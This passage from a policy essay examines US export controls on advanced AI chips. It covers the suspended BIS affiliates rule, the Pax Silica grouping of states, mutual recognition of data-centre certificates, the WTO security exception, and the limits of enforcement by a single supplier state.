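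The rule was in force for about six weeks. Federal Register (2025) records its suspension from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026. It was suspended as part of a trade truce in which China agreed in return to suspend its export restrictions on rare earths, as Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026) explains. When the suspension was due to end, BIS extended it to 10 January 2027, the date to which the two governments had extended the truce. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) notes that BIS gave no substantive reason of its own. Unless BIS acts again, the rule will return when the extended suspension ends.

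Suppose Megaspeed had set up a wholly owned subsidiary in Vietnam the day after BIS moved to list it. With the affiliates rule in force, sellers would have had to treat the subsidiary like its parent. Without the rule, BIS would have to find the subsidiary and list it by name. Until then, sellers would still have to resolve red flags, but a search of the Entity List would not show the subsidiary.

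A private scheme could have kept the 50% test in its contracts throughout the truce. This is the best argument for keeping standards out of governments' hands, because China could not have traded rare earths for changes to a private contract. But the scheme's members would then have lost sales by refusing buyers that US law allowed them to serve, and competition law protects such refusals least.

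The home state can also weaken a rule by neglecting it. BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad needed a licence. FDD, a Washington think tank that favours strict controls, infers in *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026) that American companies may have made such sales without a licence for more than a year. The guidance suggests that BIS thought some sellers had misunderstood the rule, but it does not prove that any sold without a licence, since agencies also clarify rules that nobody has broken.

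### A group of states

In December 2025 the US State Department launched Pax Silica, a possible alternative to a treaty body. Its members want to secure the supply of everything from minerals to AI data centres. Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom first signed its declaration with the United States, and Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India joined early in 2026. They agreed to cooperate on supply chains, look for joint investments and protect sensitive technology from countries of concern. The declaration is not legally binding and does not provide for inspections, certificates or penalties. Although Singapore had signed it, BIS still included the country on its list of five with a high risk of diversion eleven months later.

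The members could still build a certification scheme on top of it. Customs authorities already recognise one another's certificates for trusted traders. The United States and Singapore have done so since 2014, so a company that one has vetted can clear the other's border faster. GAO describes a US licence exception for chipmaking equipment that applies to countries that have adopted equivalent controls. The United States also set up a network with Japan and South Korea in 2024 to share information about illicit technology transfers.

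For AI chips, mutual recognition would mean that a data centre audited under Singapore's rules could buy from sellers in the United States or Taiwan without another audit. The governments would have to accept the same standard, let each other re-check a sample of sites, and publish a shared list of withdrawn certificates. None of this requires a treaty body. But if one member became lenient to attract data centres, the others would have to stop recognising its certificates, and they might hesitate to do that to an ally that hosts their military bases or buys their exports. An international body might judge more impartially, but the diamond trade's experience suggests that if it needed consensus, it might fail to reach a decision.

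Trade law is unlikely to stop such a group. The WTO's security exception lets a government take action "which it considers necessary" in certain situations, including an emergency in international relations. The United States says only the government concerned can decide whether the exception applies. WTO panels have disagreed with that view since 2019, and in December 2022 they rejected the American security defence of steel and aluminium tariffs. The United States appealed to a body that has lacked the judges to hear cases since 2019, so the rulings are not binding.

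The exception fits restrictions on chips much better than some of the measures used to enforce them. The Bureau of Industry and Security has threatened import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion. If it blocked Malaysian furniture because of a chip smuggler in Johor, the ban would be harder to justify on security grounds. Participants in the diamond scheme avoided such arguments with a waiver, but China would probably oppose one for chips.

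### Is one supplier state enough?

Events in November 2026 support the view that the United States can manage without a formal group. It wrote its rule alone, and within two days of the announcement, Singapore had offered to help with checks and Malaysia's trade minister was telling data centres to comply, as CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* reports. Neither country had signed anything new. All five countries also have a reason to improve their own controls, because BIS considers them when it decides on licences. Buyers of the best AI chips have so far had almost nowhere else to go, whereas money launderers could move to another financial centre.

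The other view is that this is still unilateral control. Malaysia and Singapore must deal with a rule they did not write, and both had to ask Washington how it would work. The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* points out that local operators in Singapore need a licence under the rule, while Amazon, Microsoft and Google do not. If private auditors checked compliance with such a rule, and BIS could overrule them or change the rule in a trade deal, the auditors would in effect be working for BIS.

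A single supplier state also has close ties to the company it regulates. In November 2026 NVIDIA's board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive after President Trump publicly called for his return, and the company's shares rose by almost a third. A government with that much interest in NVIDIA's success may be slow to punish it.

The two views predict different behaviour from host states once Chinese chips are good enough for their data centres. A host that accepts the standard as fair should keep enforcing it, while one that complies only because it needs NVIDIA will stop. In December, Johari advised operators that "Other chips are fine and operations can continue as usual," which allows for the second outcome. Giving host states a say in the standard, and refused buyers an appeal to someone outside the US government, would slow decisions but might give those states a reason to stay in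 the scheme once they could manage without American chips.
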